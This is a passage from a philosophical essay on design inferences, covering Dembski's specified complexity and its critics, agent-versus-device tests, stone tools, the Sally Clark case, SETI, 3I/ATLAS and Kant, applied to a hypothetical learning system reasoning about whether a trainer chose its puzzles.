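An event is specified if it fits a pattern that we could have described without looking at the event. This condition is needed because improbability alone means little, since any particular long sequence of coin tosses is improbable. Similarly, hitting a target is impressive only if the archer didn't paint the target around the arrow afterward.

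To decide how improbable an event must be to rule out chance, Dembski estimated how many events anyone could ever have specified. There are about 10^80 particles in the observable universe, each can change state at most 10^45 times a second, and he allowed 10^25 seconds. Multiplying these gives 10^150, so he concluded that chance can't explain a specified event with a probability below about 1 in 10^150.

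Everyday cases need a less extreme limit. Dembski's favourite example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who was supposed to choose at random which party to list first on ballots. The Democrats came first in 40 of 41 elections. Of the 2^41 possible sequences, 42 put the Democrats first at least 40 times, so the probability of a fair draw favouring them this heavily is 42/2^41, or about 1 in 52 billion. The judges did not believe the result was luck.

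Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, agree that Caputo probably cheated, but not that the filter explains why we should think so. The result counts against him because it is much more probable if he favoured his own party than if he drew fairly. The filter leaves out how probable the evidence is given design. It uses only the probability given chance, and rejects chance when that probability is low enough.

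They show why this can't be right with the example of an urn that we know contains either 10% or 1% green balls. We draw ten balls, returning each before drawing the next, and seven are green. The probability of this is about 1 in 114,000 if 10% of the balls are green and about 1 in 860 billion if 1% are. If low probability were enough to reject a hypothesis, we might have to reject both, although one of them is true. If we compare the two probabilities instead, the evidence favours 10% by about 7.5 million to one.

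Fitelson and colleagues also object to the bound itself, because limiting how many events anyone can specify doesn't limit how improbable those events can be. The filter also requires us to eliminate every possible chance explanation, not just the ones we have thought of. So besides being too quick to reject chance, the filter sets too demanding a standard for inferring design. Paley could reasonably prefer a watchmaker to loose matter without claiming to know every other way a watch might arise.

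In *Specification*, Dembski (2005) replied that we may ignore unknown chance hypotheses, since the possibility that we have missed one is no reason to think we have. Scientists do often reason by elimination. In an article for Metanexus, he added that his method is not purely eliminative because it takes knowledge to find the right pattern. But we can know a pattern without knowing what can produce it. Before 1859, natural selection was one of the unknown explanations that Paley's readers would have ignored under Dembski's rule.

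His other reply, that the comparative method secretly depends on specification, is wrong. He says we can't judge Caputo by the exact sequence of ballots, since every sequence is equally improbable by chance. In his view, we have to group all the sequences with at least 40 Democrats, and only a theory of specification tells us to do that. But suppose a cheat would put the Democrats first 95% of the time. The probability of the exact sequence is then 0.95^40 × 0.05, or about 0.0064, compared with 1/2^41 under fair draws. The exact sequence therefore favours cheating by about 14 billion to one, without any grouping. We do have to avoid inventing a cheat who wanted precisely this sequence, but we can do that by asking what cheats usually want.

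Dembski rejects that question too. He imagines aliens arriving with proof that they could have built the first animals and were here at the right time. He asks why this should make design a better explanation, since the facts of biology would be the same as before. But the aliens' proof would change both the prior probability of a designer and our estimate of what the designer would make. Similarly, if the example learner discovered that its world contained people who train machines, it would have good reason to be more confident that it had a trainer, even though its puzzles hadn't changed.

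### A score for specified complexity

Dembski's 2005 paper also replaced the filter's separate conditions with a single number, which he called specified complexity:

χ = −log₂[10^120 × φ(T) × P(T | H)]

H is a chance hypothesis, T is the pattern, and φ(T) is the number of patterns that an observer could describe at least as simply as T. In the archer analogy, φ(T) corresponds to the number of targets on the wall, and 10^120 to the number of arrows. The figure of 10^120, which replaces the old estimate of 10^150, is the physicist Seth Lloyd's upper limit on the number of operations on single bits that the observable universe could have performed. If χ is greater than 1, the quantity in brackets is less than a half, and Dembski says we should reject H.

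For 1,000 heads in a row, φ(T) is 2, since only 1,000 tails is as simple to describe. The probability is 1 in 2^1,000, and 10^120 is about 2^399, so χ is 1,000 − 1 − 399, or 600. For 100 heads, χ is about −300, so we can't reject luck if we count every opportunity in the universe. But Dembski lets us use the actual number of opportunities when it is far smaller. If one person made a single attempt of 100 tosses and got all heads, χ would be 99.

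He also applied the formula to the flagellum, which he described as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". A vocabulary of 100,000 basic concepts allows about 10^20 descriptions of four concepts or fewer, so the flagellum would pass if its probability was below 1 in 2 × 10^140. The flagellum's probability has to allow for evolution by natural selection, and Dembski admitted that nobody had calculated it precisely, though he thought early estimates pointed to design. Without a probability, the formula gives no result. Behe's critics and defenders were also arguing over whether selection could have produced the flagellum.

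In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, Dembski concedes that the 2005 paper deserved its poor reception because it was unclear. The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), which he wrote with the computer scientist Winston Ewert, uses a simpler measure. The specified complexity of an event is −log₂ of its probability, minus the length in bits of the shortest description that identifies it. Dembski and Ewert calculated a score of −4 for random proteins that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and 215 for the evolution of one fold of beta-lactamase, a protein that protects bacteria from penicillin. Dembski accepts that critics can dispute such estimates, and says it is far from clear how to calculate the probability of forming the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, with or without natural selection.

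### A thousand heads

The version of the measure that is easiest to examine is the one in Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*. For an observed result x, it is

A(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | C)

P(x) is the probability of x under a stated chance hypothesis. C is the context, meaning information we already have, such as a dictionary. K(x | C) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x when the program that prints it can also use C.

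Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row and the chance hypothesis is that it is fair. Then P(x) is 1 in 2^1,000, and the first term is 1,000 bits. A program can print this result using the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat "heads". By the paper's method, the number takes about 20 bits, and the instruction takes some fixed number of bits, c. The score is therefore at least 980 − c. We can't be sure this is the shortest program, but a shorter one would only raise the score. For an ordinary jumble of 1,000 heads and tails, which the program has to list in full, the method gives a score of −20 − c.

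These scores matter because of a theorem, which Ewert (2013) stated with Dembski and Robert Marks. If the chance hypothesis is true, the probability of a score of b bits or more is at most 2^−b. *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014) found serious faults in the original argument but proved the theorem correctly, and later showed that it follows from a very simple result in probability. The proof takes three steps:

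1. If x scores at least b, then P(x) is at most 2^−b × 2^−K(x | C).
2. Add this up over every x that scores at least b. Their total probability is at most 2^−b times the sum of their weights, 2^−K(x | C).
3. As long as no program is the beginning of a longer one, these weights sum to at most 1, so the total probability is at most 2^−b.

Poker can be used to check the theorem. There are 2,598,960 possible hands, so each has about 21.3 bits of improbability. Ewert and colleagues describe a royal flush by choosing one of ten types of hand and then one of four suits, which takes 5.3 bits and leaves a score of 16. Under the theorem, a score this high should turn up at most once in about 65,000 hands. Royal flushes turn up about once in 650,000 hands, which is within that limit.

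So the measure works as a test of a chance hypothesis. Even if c were 100 bits, a fair coin would produce a score as high as that of 1,000 heads at most once in 2^880 trials. But if the coin has two heads, P(x) is 1 and the score is −20 − c. The score can't show whether the two-headed coin came from a magician or from a fault at the mint.

The output of a mindless process can also score high against the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. A typical run of 1,000 tosses scores about 62 − c against a fair coin, and −20 − c against a coin with the right bias. Ewert and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not rule out a more accurate model. They calculate a score of 256 bits (less some small terms) for proteins that fold, but point out that their chance hypothesis picks each letter of DNA at random, unlike Darwinian evolution.

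The score also depends on the context. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", tested against randomly chosen letters, scores 25 bits if the context is the *Oxford English Dictionary* and 168 bits if it is a ten-word dictionary that includes all the words in the sentence. (Both figures leave out c.) If we chose those ten words after reading the sentence, we would be fitting the context to the sentence, and the theorem would no longer apply.

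A rearrangement of the formula shows what a high score does support:

A(x) = log₂[2^−K(x | C) / P(x)]

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the simplicity prior with chance. In this form, the measure is an ordinary comparison of two hypotheses, although *Order, Organization, and Randomness*, a philosophical critique of it, calls it a mathematical hybrid. The alternative to chance is that something with a short description produced the result, which could be a two-headed coin or a sorting program as well as a mind.

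### Simple processes and changing probabilities

Elsberry and Shallit (2009) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski’s “complex specified information”*. They argue that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computation, and that nature has many ways of computing. In 1967, for example, the astronomer Jocelyn Bell recorded radio pulses that arrived every 1.337 seconds. They were regular enough to suggest design, but they came from a spinning star.

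Ewert and colleagues later replied that a short program may take an astronomically long time to run, so a simple description doesn't mean that a simple process could have produced the thing in practice. This is true, and it rules out some mindless explanations, but not natural selection, which has acted on vast populations for billions of years and doesn't need to search through all the possibilities.

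Elsberry and Shallit's most damaging criticism is that Dembski calculates probabilities in different ways in different places. In the film *Contact*, astronomers receive a signal that lists prime numbers. Dembski discusses a version with 1,000 symbols, each a 0 or a 1, and gives it a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, as if a fair coin had chosen each symbol. But 1s are much more common than 0s in the signal. If the source sends 1s and 0s at the frequencies found in the signal, the probability is about 3 in 10^48, far above Dembski's limit of 1 in 10^150.

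Dembski is equally inconsistent about Dawkins's program that evolves a line from *Hamlet*. In one passage he says the line has no complexity because the program was certain to produce it, but in another he calls it highly improbable, as if the letters were random. Elsberry and Shallit conclude that his approach has no simple fix. The 2014 formula does remove the ambiguity, because it requires us to state the chance hypothesis, and its result bears only on that hypothesis.

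In *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski tried to rule out selection more generally. The title comes from theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring a set of candidates. Dembski inferred that selection can't do better than blind search unless an intelligence has supplied suitable information.

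The inference fails because the average includes every conceivable scoring rule, and most of these have no pattern. Suppose four molecules each score 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible sets of scores. Molecule A scores 1 in eight of these sets, and molecule B scores 1 in four of those eight. A's success is then no reason to try B, however similar the two are. In real chemistry, similar molecules often bind to the same protein, so A's success is a reason to try a similar molecule. Selection likewise works because small changes to an organism often have small effects. The theorems do support the more modest claim that a search succeeds only when the scoring suits it, which the Avida experiment also illustrated. But the laws of physics can make the scoring suitable, and the fine-tuning argument is about whether someone chose those laws.

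### Goals or mechanisms

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) ask a narrower question and state both hypotheses they compare. They call something an agent if we describe its behaviour by a goal it pursues, and a device if we describe its behaviour by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They developed the distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on how we predict what things will do.

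The same system can fit either description, so the test asks which predicts its behaviour better:

1. List many possible devices, each with a prior probability, and average the probabilities they give to the observed behaviour. Call the result M_d.
2. List many possible goals in the same way, and work out what an agent with each goal would do in its surroundings. Allow for some mistakes, and average the probabilities to get M_g.
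3. Start with even odds. The probability that the system is an agent is then M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The experiments used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still left 4^24 possible rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took the best next step. The figures below come from the probabilities in the paper:

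| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The second result shows that inefficient behaviour can still be good evidence of a goal. The balloon was so hard to reach that a device was unlikely to get there at all. But the last result is misleading. A hypothesis that gave each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would have beaten the device explanation by about 20 to 1. That hypothesis wasn't on the list, so the test gave a fairly confident answer even though neither explanation was much good.

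The results also depend on which agents are on the list. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The evidence overwhelmingly favoured an agent if the listed agents could change their goals, and a device if they couldn't.

A longer list of devices creates the opposite problem. If it includes every possible program, it includes programs that calculate what an agent would do and then do it. However long we watch, the agent explanation's advantage then can't exceed a limit set by the length of the code for that calculation. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but we again have to choose how large the penalty is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues, argues more generally that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference.

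More importantly, the test classifies things by how they behave, not by their origins. A thermostat is about as easy to describe by a rule as by a goal, although somebody designed it. The experimenters could steer the triangle along any path, so a person might have been steering the one that ran in circles. The test would still have correctly classified it as a device, because it behaved like one.

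### Testing a stream of tasks

Suppose that 64 of the example learner's puzzles alternate between two families of proteins. If each family were equally likely every time, the probability of this exact sequence would be 1 in 2^64. If the learner can describe the alternation in 24 bits, the score is 40, and random choice would produce a score that high at most once in about a trillion sequences. The learner can safely conclude that the puzzles were not chosen at random. But a program that takes puzzles from two lists in turn would produce the alternation every time, so the score against that hypothesis is −24.

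The learner also has to account for the number of tests it runs. If it tests a million separate stretches of its record, it could expect about one score of 20 bits or more by chance. With that correction, the test is a good way to find order that needs an explanation, and using it requires no knowledge of trainers. The learner then has to compare the possible explanations by other means.

To use the second test, the learner would treat whatever supplies its puzzles as the system, with the learner's scores as inputs and the next puzzles as outputs. Suppose the puzzles get harder after high scores and easier after low ones. The supplier could be following that rule or could have the goal of keeping the learner's success rate steady. Like a thermostat, the supplier is about as easy to describe by a rule as by a goal, so the test would do little to show whether it has a goal.

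New situations would be more informative. Suppose there are eight kinds of remedial puzzle, and after each of ten failures the supplier sends the kind that best teaches the missing skill. If the learner failed in the same way all ten times, a device would need only one rule to do this, and a randomly chosen rule would be right with a probability of 1/8. If the learner failed in ten different ways, the device would need ten rules, and the probability that ten randomly chosen rules are all right is 1 in 8^10, or about 1 in a billion.

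The learner must also allow for not knowing the supplier's goal. Suppose it considers 1,000 equally probable goals. One is to teach it, and the others call for remedies unrelated to the learner's needs. If all ten failures are alike, about one goal in eight happens to call for the right puzzle, so the evidence favours neither an agent nor a device. If all ten are different, the teaching goal is almost certainly the only one that calls for the right puzzles, and the evidence favours an agent by about a million to one.

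This would be good evidence that something was steering the learner towards greater skill, but not that a person was doing the steering, because a program written to maximise the learner's progress would behave the same way. The test could also miss a real trainer. Someone who spent a year carefully choosing every puzzle, put them in a fixed list and then left would look to the learner exactly like a device.

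## Why are design inferences trusted in archaeology, forensics and SETI?

Archaeologists infer from chipped stones that someone made tools, and courts infer from wounds that someone committed murder, without any agreed formula for detecting design. Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) hope to infer from a radio signal that someone engineered it. Defenders of intelligent design argue that anyone who accepts such inferences should accept the same reasoning about nature. TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CI190* traces the comparison with SETI to Dembski's 1998 article *Science and Design*.

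A reader suggested to the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig that we recognise a tomahawk as designed only because we know that people make tomahawks. In *Design Inferences and Familiarity*, Craig (2009) replies with the example of astronauts who find a pile of machinery on the far side of the moon. They know that no country left it there and may not know what it does, but he argues that they would still be right to infer a designer. Craig concludes that design has recognisable marks, such as Dembski's combination of improbability and an independent pattern, and that familiarity with the maker is "a red herring".

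Craig is right that we don't need to have met the maker. But the astronauts in his example know a good deal about what happens on the moon when nobody intervenes, including that impacts, lava and dust don't produce machinery. He comes close to accepting this when he says that doubts about whether trees are designed are really doubts about whether trees are improbable. So the comparison depends on how each field finds out what can happen without a designer.

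### Knapped stones and broken stones

A knapper makes stone tools by striking flakes off a larger piece, the core. The blow has to land near an edge where two faces meet at less than 90 degrees. Flint then breaks along a curved surface like the inside of a shell, which archaeologists call a conchoidal fracture. The flake has a swelling just below the point of impact.

Frost, rivers and the weight of soil also break stones, and occasionally produce a perfect flake. Archaeologists therefore look for several signs together. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) lists five: many pieces in a small area, rock types in proportions that differ from the local supply, repeated conchoidal flakes, cores with overlapping scars, and suitable striking angles.

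Archaeologists learned to be this careful partly from a long dispute about eoliths, or "dawn stones". From the 1880s Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in Kent, collected crudely chipped flints from very old gravels, and the geologist Joseph Prestwich agreed that people had made them. Other collectors found similar stones in much older deposits. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule visited a cement works where machines stirred chalk and water in tanks. Flints that knocked together in the tanks came out looking like eoliths. A few years later the archaeologist Henri Breuil found chipped flints in French deposits more than 50 million years old, some of them still lying beside the blocks they had broken from.

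In 1939 Alfred Barnes devised a test to distinguish worked stones from naturally broken ones by measuring their angles. Knappers need acute edges, but natural pressure often breaks stones at blunter angles. Barnes proposed that a collection was human work only if no more than a quarter of its angles were 90 degrees or wider. The test applies to collections because a single natural flake can have any angle. Eoliths failed it, and most archaeologists stopped regarding them as tools. They had settled the question by studying how stones break without human involvement.

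A flake's angles cannot show whether anyone meant to make it. In *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (2016), Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues reported that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil pound stones together and produce sharp conchoidal flakes by accident. According to Scientific American's *Monkeys Make Stone "Tools"*, nobody has seen the monkeys use the flakes. They lick the pounded stone, perhaps for its mineral dust. Their flakes cast doubt on whether people made the chipped stones found at nearby Pedra Furada, which some archaeologists had taken as evidence of very early people in South America.

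The 2023 study found the same thing in Thailand, where long-tailed macaques crack oil palm nuts with stones. The researchers collected 1,119 pieces of stone from 40 nut-cracking sites and compared the flakes with early tools between 3.3 and about 1.5 million years old. Macaque flakes could replace at least a fifth of a typical early collection before the difference became statistically detectable. Proffitt and colleagues think archaeologists would probably have taken the stones for deliberate tools if nobody had watched the monkeys. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) then reported accidental flakes from another capuchin species, and concluded that such flakes are a universal by-product of primates pounding with stones.

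The case for early toolmaking still holds despite these findings, because other evidence supports it. Macaque flakes have less cutting edge for their weight than the flakes in any of the early collections, and early toolmakers turned a core to strike it from several sides more often than macaques do. Bones from Ethiopia about 3.3 million years old have cut marks. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Proffitt, who "wouldn't go so far as" to say that all the old material was made unintentionally.

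An archaeologist who found the macaques' stones would have been right to infer that an animal had been striking them for a purpose, but wrong about what the purpose was, which was to eat nuts. So a marker can be reliable evidence of an agent and still mislead us about what the agent wanted.

### One in 73 million

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden natural deaths that nobody can explain) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He started from an estimate that one baby in 8,543 in such families dies this way, and squared it:

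(1/8,543)² = 1/72,982,849

Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that one cot death in a family does not make another more likely. But brothers share genes and a home, so whatever put the first at risk may well have put the second at risk too. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that a cot death was five to six times as likely in a family that had already had one.

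Even a correct figure would have misled the jury if they heard nothing else. It gives the probability that two cot deaths will happen in a family, and it is easy to mistake this for the probability that Clark was innocent. Two murders are also very rare. Let C be two cot deaths, M two murders, and E the fact that both babies died. Since E is certain under either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1, and

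P(C | E) / P(M | E) = P(C) / P(M)

Hill put the probability of two cot deaths at about 1 in 297,000 and that of two murders at about 1 in 2.7 million. The odds were therefore about 9 to 1 in favour of cot deaths before anyone considered the medical evidence. These are rough estimates, and with other assumptions Hill got odds of about half that. If the odds started at 9 to 1 and the medical findings were 20 times as probable given murder as given cot deaths, the odds would become about 2 to 1 in favour of murder, which is far too low to convict.

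The comparison also left out other natural causes. In 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions after Clark's supporters discovered that a pathologist had not disclosed tests showing bacteria in the second baby's body, a sign of possible infection. The judges criticised the 1 in 73 million figure as well.

Meadow's figure can lead to the same mistake as Dembski's filter. Forensic scientists can avoid it by asking how probable the evidence is on the prosecution's account and on the defence's. They can usually estimate both, because they know a lot about how people behave and how bodies fail.

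### Why SETI looks for a simple tone

Most radio searches look for a narrow-band signal, which occupies only a few hertz of the radio spectrum and would sound like a steady whistle. Shostak (2005), an astronomer at the SETI Institute, says in *SETI and Intelligent Design* that the searchers' instruments are largely insensitive to any message a signal might carry. He rejects the comparison with intelligent design partly because its supporters infer a designer from complexity, whereas a pure tone is about as simple as a signal can be.

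No known natural source produces such a tone. The narrowest natural signals come from masers, clouds of gas that amplify radio waves, and even these spread over hundreds of times more of the spectrum. But a sender has good reason to use a narrow signal, because concentrating power at one frequency means less of it is needed to stand out from the background noise.

The Panda's Thumb's *SETI vs ID* (2005) quotes Dembski's answer that his criterion also covers narrow-band signals. He is right, because by "complex" he means improbable, and a pure tone is easy to describe and very improbable if only known natural sources are at work. But astronomers can call it improbable only because they have spent decades recording what stars, planets and gas clouds emit. Shostak's point about context is therefore better than his point about complexity. A giant green square in another solar system would be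 a sign of intelligence because we know roughly what stars and planets do.

Astronomers could still be wrong about what nature can do. The SETI League, an association of amateur searchers, admits that a narrow-band signal might come from an unknown natural source. Something similar happened in 1967, when regular pulses detected by Jocelyn Bell turned out to come from the first known pulsar. Her team at Cambridge half-jokingly named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". They checked whether the timing of the pulses varied as it would if the transmitter were on a planet circling a star, and found only the effect of the Earth's motion. Bell then found a second source in another part of the sky. A new kind of star was a much better explanation than two civilisations signalling to us in the same way. Shostak adds that pulsars flash across the whole radio spectrum, which would waste most of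 a transmitter's power.

SETI searches must also rule out signals from our own technology, which produces narrow-band signals all the time. In 2019 the Parkes telescope in Australia observed Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun, for the Breakthrough Listen search. It recorded a narrow tone near 982 MHz, later named BLC1, for more than two hours. The tone appeared when the telescope pointed at the star and disappeared when it pointed elsewhere. In 2021 a team led by Sofia Sheikh found dozens of similar tones in the same data, at frequencies that fitted combinations of those used by common electronic clocks. Some appeared even when the telescope pointed away from the star. BLC1 was interference from Earth that happened to come and go in step with the telescope's movements.

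The narrow bandwidth was a correct sign of technology, and further tests were needed only to find out whose technology it was.

### The dispute over 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object seen passing through the solar system. Later that month, in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) considered whether it might be a spacecraft, possibly a hostile one. They described the work as largely a pedagogical exercise and did not commit to the hypothesis.

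Their most striking figure was for the object's close passes by Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They kept its path fixed and calculated how likely it was to come as close to each planet as it did, if it could have arrived at any time. The probabilities were 5.53%, 3.97% and 2.20%, which multiply to about 0.005%.

This calculation draws each target around the place where the planet turned out to be. Passes with chances of 1%, 5% and 9% would have looked just as remarkable, because their product is slightly smaller. To find out how surprising the result is, we need the probability of getting any three figures whose product is this small. If x is the product and L is the natural logarithm of 1/x, that probability is

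x × (1 + L + L²/2) ≈ 0.29%

This is about 60 times the original figure. There are also 56 ways to choose three planets from eight. If any three would have impressed the researchers equally, the probability of such a coincidence could be as high as 16%. New England Skeptical Society (2026) makes a similar complaint about another figure, for the tilt of the object's orbit, and calls it a "lottery fallacy".

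Hibberd and colleagues also suggested that a spacecraft might have kept its distance from Earth to avoid detection, so near and distant passes could both support their hypothesis. They had counted the lack of cometary gas as evidence of technology, but telescopes soon recorded clear cometary activity. They had also calculated that the best time to arrive at Earth was between 21 November and 5 December, but the object made its closest approach on 19 December, when it was nearly twice as far from Earth as the sun is.

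Several groups listened for transmissions anyway. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, point out that we know interstellar probes are possible, because the two Voyager spacecraft are on their way to becoming interstellar objects for somebody else. Their search shows how much a reliable inference has to exclude:

| Stage | Signals left |
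|---|---|
| Narrow-band signals in 7.25 hours of data | about 74 million |
| After removing frequencies crowded with human transmissions | about 11 million |
| After removing signals whose frequency changed at the wrong rate | about 2 million |
| After comparing the object with a nearby patch of sky | 211 |
| After people looked at each one | 0 |

The third row relies on the Doppler effect. If a transmitter accelerates at a rate a relative to the telescope, a signal of frequency f drifts by a × f / c each second, where c is the speed of light. For this object, a signal at 8.7 GHz should have drifted by about 1 hertz per second. A signal from a transmitter on the ground near the telescope would not normally drift like that.

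*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports a search on 18 December with a larger telescope, pointed alternately at the object and away from it. Nine signals passed the automatic checks, but all were interference. The search ruled out a steady transmitter of more than 0.1 watts within the frequencies covered; a mobile phone emits about 1 watt. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (Li, Tao and Zhang, 2026) lowered the limit to about 0.003 watts. These searches could not detect a silent probe, so the case for a comet rests mainly on the object's gas and chemistry. *Older than the Sun* (ESO) reports chemical measurements suggesting that it came from the outskirts of an old star system and may be much older than the sun. In September 2026, *New Revelations About the Origin of Interstellar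 Comet 3I/ATLAS* (Williams) described further evidence that it formed in extreme cold.

Loeb now says that the object is most likely natural, according to IFLScience. Szocik and Loeb (2026), in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, accept that it is an active comet but defend the "Loeb Scale", a measure of how anomalous an object is, on which this one scored 4. They sensibly treat the score as a reason to look more closely while there is time, not as the probability of an artificial origin. They also accept the philosopher Christopher Cowie's warning that when the known natural explanations are unsatisfactory, the right one may be natural and still unknown.

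### Four conditions, and the theological case

These fields make mistakes, but they have ways of finding them, and the ways are much alike:

| Condition | Stone tools | Suspicious deaths | Radio signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of maker | People and other primates strike stones | People kill, at roughly known rates | People build transmitters |
| Independent traces | Cut bones, stone carried from elsewhere | Injuries, witnesses, records | Position in the sky, drift in frequency |
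| Known rivals | Frost, rivers, soil pressure | Disease and accident | Pulsars, masers, interference |
| Repeatable tests | New digs, knapping experiments | Analysis by a second laboratory | Pointing the telescope again |

SETI has the weakest record because it has never found extraterrestrial intelligence. But Breakthrough Listen has tested its equipment on the signal from Voyager 1 and shown that its methods can detect at least one distant machine.

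The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes design inferences as largely unproblematic when the agent is human or alien, and says objections typically arise when the designer is more exotic or supernatural. The four conditions give reasons for this distinction, which could otherwise look like prejudice.

Makers are predictable because they have limits. Archaeologists expect acute edges because a knapper can't easily strike flakes from blunt ones, and astronomers expect narrowband signals because senders have reason to save energy. Theists can say that we are familiar with minds, and that God is a mind without our limits. But nothing is difficult for an omnipotent maker, and it has no need to save energy, so we can't predict its methods in this way.

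Independent traces of a designer are hard to find within natural theology, because it sets revelation aside. A theist who also appeals to miracles or religious experience argues more like an archaeologist, using several kinds of evidence that might agree. But the theist then has to defend each kind.

Of the two main theological arguments, the one from organisms has a known rival in natural selection, but nobody knows what besides design might have fixed the constants of physics. Nor can anyone observe how universes turn out without a designer, as Boule observed machinery at a cement works chipping flints into shapes that looked like tools.

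An astronomer can test whether a signal comes from a star by pointing the telescope away from it and checking that the signal stops. Most theists believe that God sustains everything, so on their view there is no place without God's action to use for comparison.

Someone can therefore accept that flint tools were designed and remain unconvinced by the theological argument without applying a double standard, though this doesn't show that there is no designer. The comparison would be much stronger for a discovery that met the conditions, such as a readable text in the DNA of some bacterium. Biologists who found one could reasonably infer that somebody had put it there, and would start by asking which laboratories could have done it.

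### Where a trainer fits

The example learner's trainer is a finite, natural agent, the kind of maker that SETI looks for. Concluding that such an agent made the puzzles is therefore no stranger than an astronomer concluding that one built a transmitter. But astronomers already know of one species that builds transmitters, whereas the learner knows of no makers apart from itself. It can guess that making puzzles takes any finite trainer some effort or resources, but not which kinds or how much.

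The learner is better placed to recognise some rival explanations because it knows chemistry. Suppose its puzzles give the distances between atoms to six decimal places, and the last three digits are always zeros. If those digits were random, the probability that 20 distances would all end in three zeros would be 1 in 10^60. The pattern is simple, like a narrow-band tone, and nothing the learner knows about molecules would produce it.

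As with BLC1, the learner would still have to find the source. Whatever delivers its inputs might round every number, so the learner should check whether its rewards also end in three zeros. If they don't, something probably rounded the distances before they became part of a puzzle. It could equally have been the trainer, an instrument, or chemists who recorded the distances years earlier and knew nothing of the learner.

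The learner could also repeat the mistake about the monkeys' flakes. Its puzzles might mostly use proteins that form crystals easily, because chemists long relied on crystals to work out the shapes of proteins. People working for a purpose would have caused this pattern without intending it. If the learner concluded that its trainer had a special interest in crystals, it would have correctly inferred that people were acting for a purpose but misidentified that purpose.

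## Can things be treated as purposive without belief in a designer?

A learner that can't tell who chose its puzzles might still learn something by asking what the puzzles are for. Anatomists often ask this about organs, whether or not they believe in God. Immanuel Kant thought the idea of a designer could properly guide our study of living things but couldn't tell us where they came from. He reached this view partly by working out how much the design argument could prove.

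### An architect but not a creator

Kant calls the design argument the physico-theological proof. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he writes that it "always deserves to be mentioned with respect". It is the oldest and clearest of the proofs of God, and it helps science by suggesting purposes that observers would otherwise have missed. He sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The world is full of signs of an order that serves some purpose.
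2. Things don't have this order by their own nature. So many different things could not have worked together for definite ends unless a rational being had chosen and arranged them.
3. So the world has an intelligent cause, or more than one, which acts freely and not blindly.
4. The parts of the world fit together like the parts of a single structure, so there is one such cause.

Kant accepts the comparison of nature with houses, ships and watches, though he doubts that it would survive close examination. He says that if we are going to name a cause at all, the safest analogy is with products whose cause we fully understand. He objects to how much people conclude from the comparison.

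A builder arranges timber but doesn't make the wood. Kant argues that order in the world could likewise show at most that an architect arranged its matter, always hampered by the material available. To show that someone also created the matter, we would have to prove that matter could not have become orderly under general laws unless a supreme wisdom had produced it, and no comparison with human craft can prove that.

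Even a very impressive architect would not be God. Like Philo, Kant thinks we can't infer unlimited power from the part of the world we have seen. He adds that when we use words such as "astounding", we are only comparing the maker's power with our own.

Kant thinks that defenders of the design argument get from an architect to God by switching arguments without saying so. They start from the claim that the world's order is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. They then add that contingent things must depend on something that exists necessarily, which is the cosmological proof, and that a necessary being must have every perfection. Kant says this step relies on the ontological proof, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of a most perfect being. He rejects that proof because analysing a concept can never show that anything matches it. If he is right, the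 design argument can't establish God's existence without relying on a proof that fails.

### What if the designer is finite?

Someone who argues only for a finite designer doesn't need either of the borrowed proofs, which only serve to turn an architect into an unlimited creator. Kant more or less agrees in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), where he says the problem looks easy if we reduce a deity to an intelligent being, perhaps one of several, with great but limited powers. He adds that we can't much blame the ancients for believing in such gods, since they found good and bad mixed together in nature.

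But Kant has another objection, which also applies to some finite designers. He holds that the principle that events have causes is valid only within possible experience. It is therefore speculation to infer from the world's order that it has an architect entirely distinct from it, however limited that architect's powers. The objection does not apply to an architect within nature, but such an architect would have causes of its own, like everything else we experience. Having causes is compatible with being a trainer, though not with being God.

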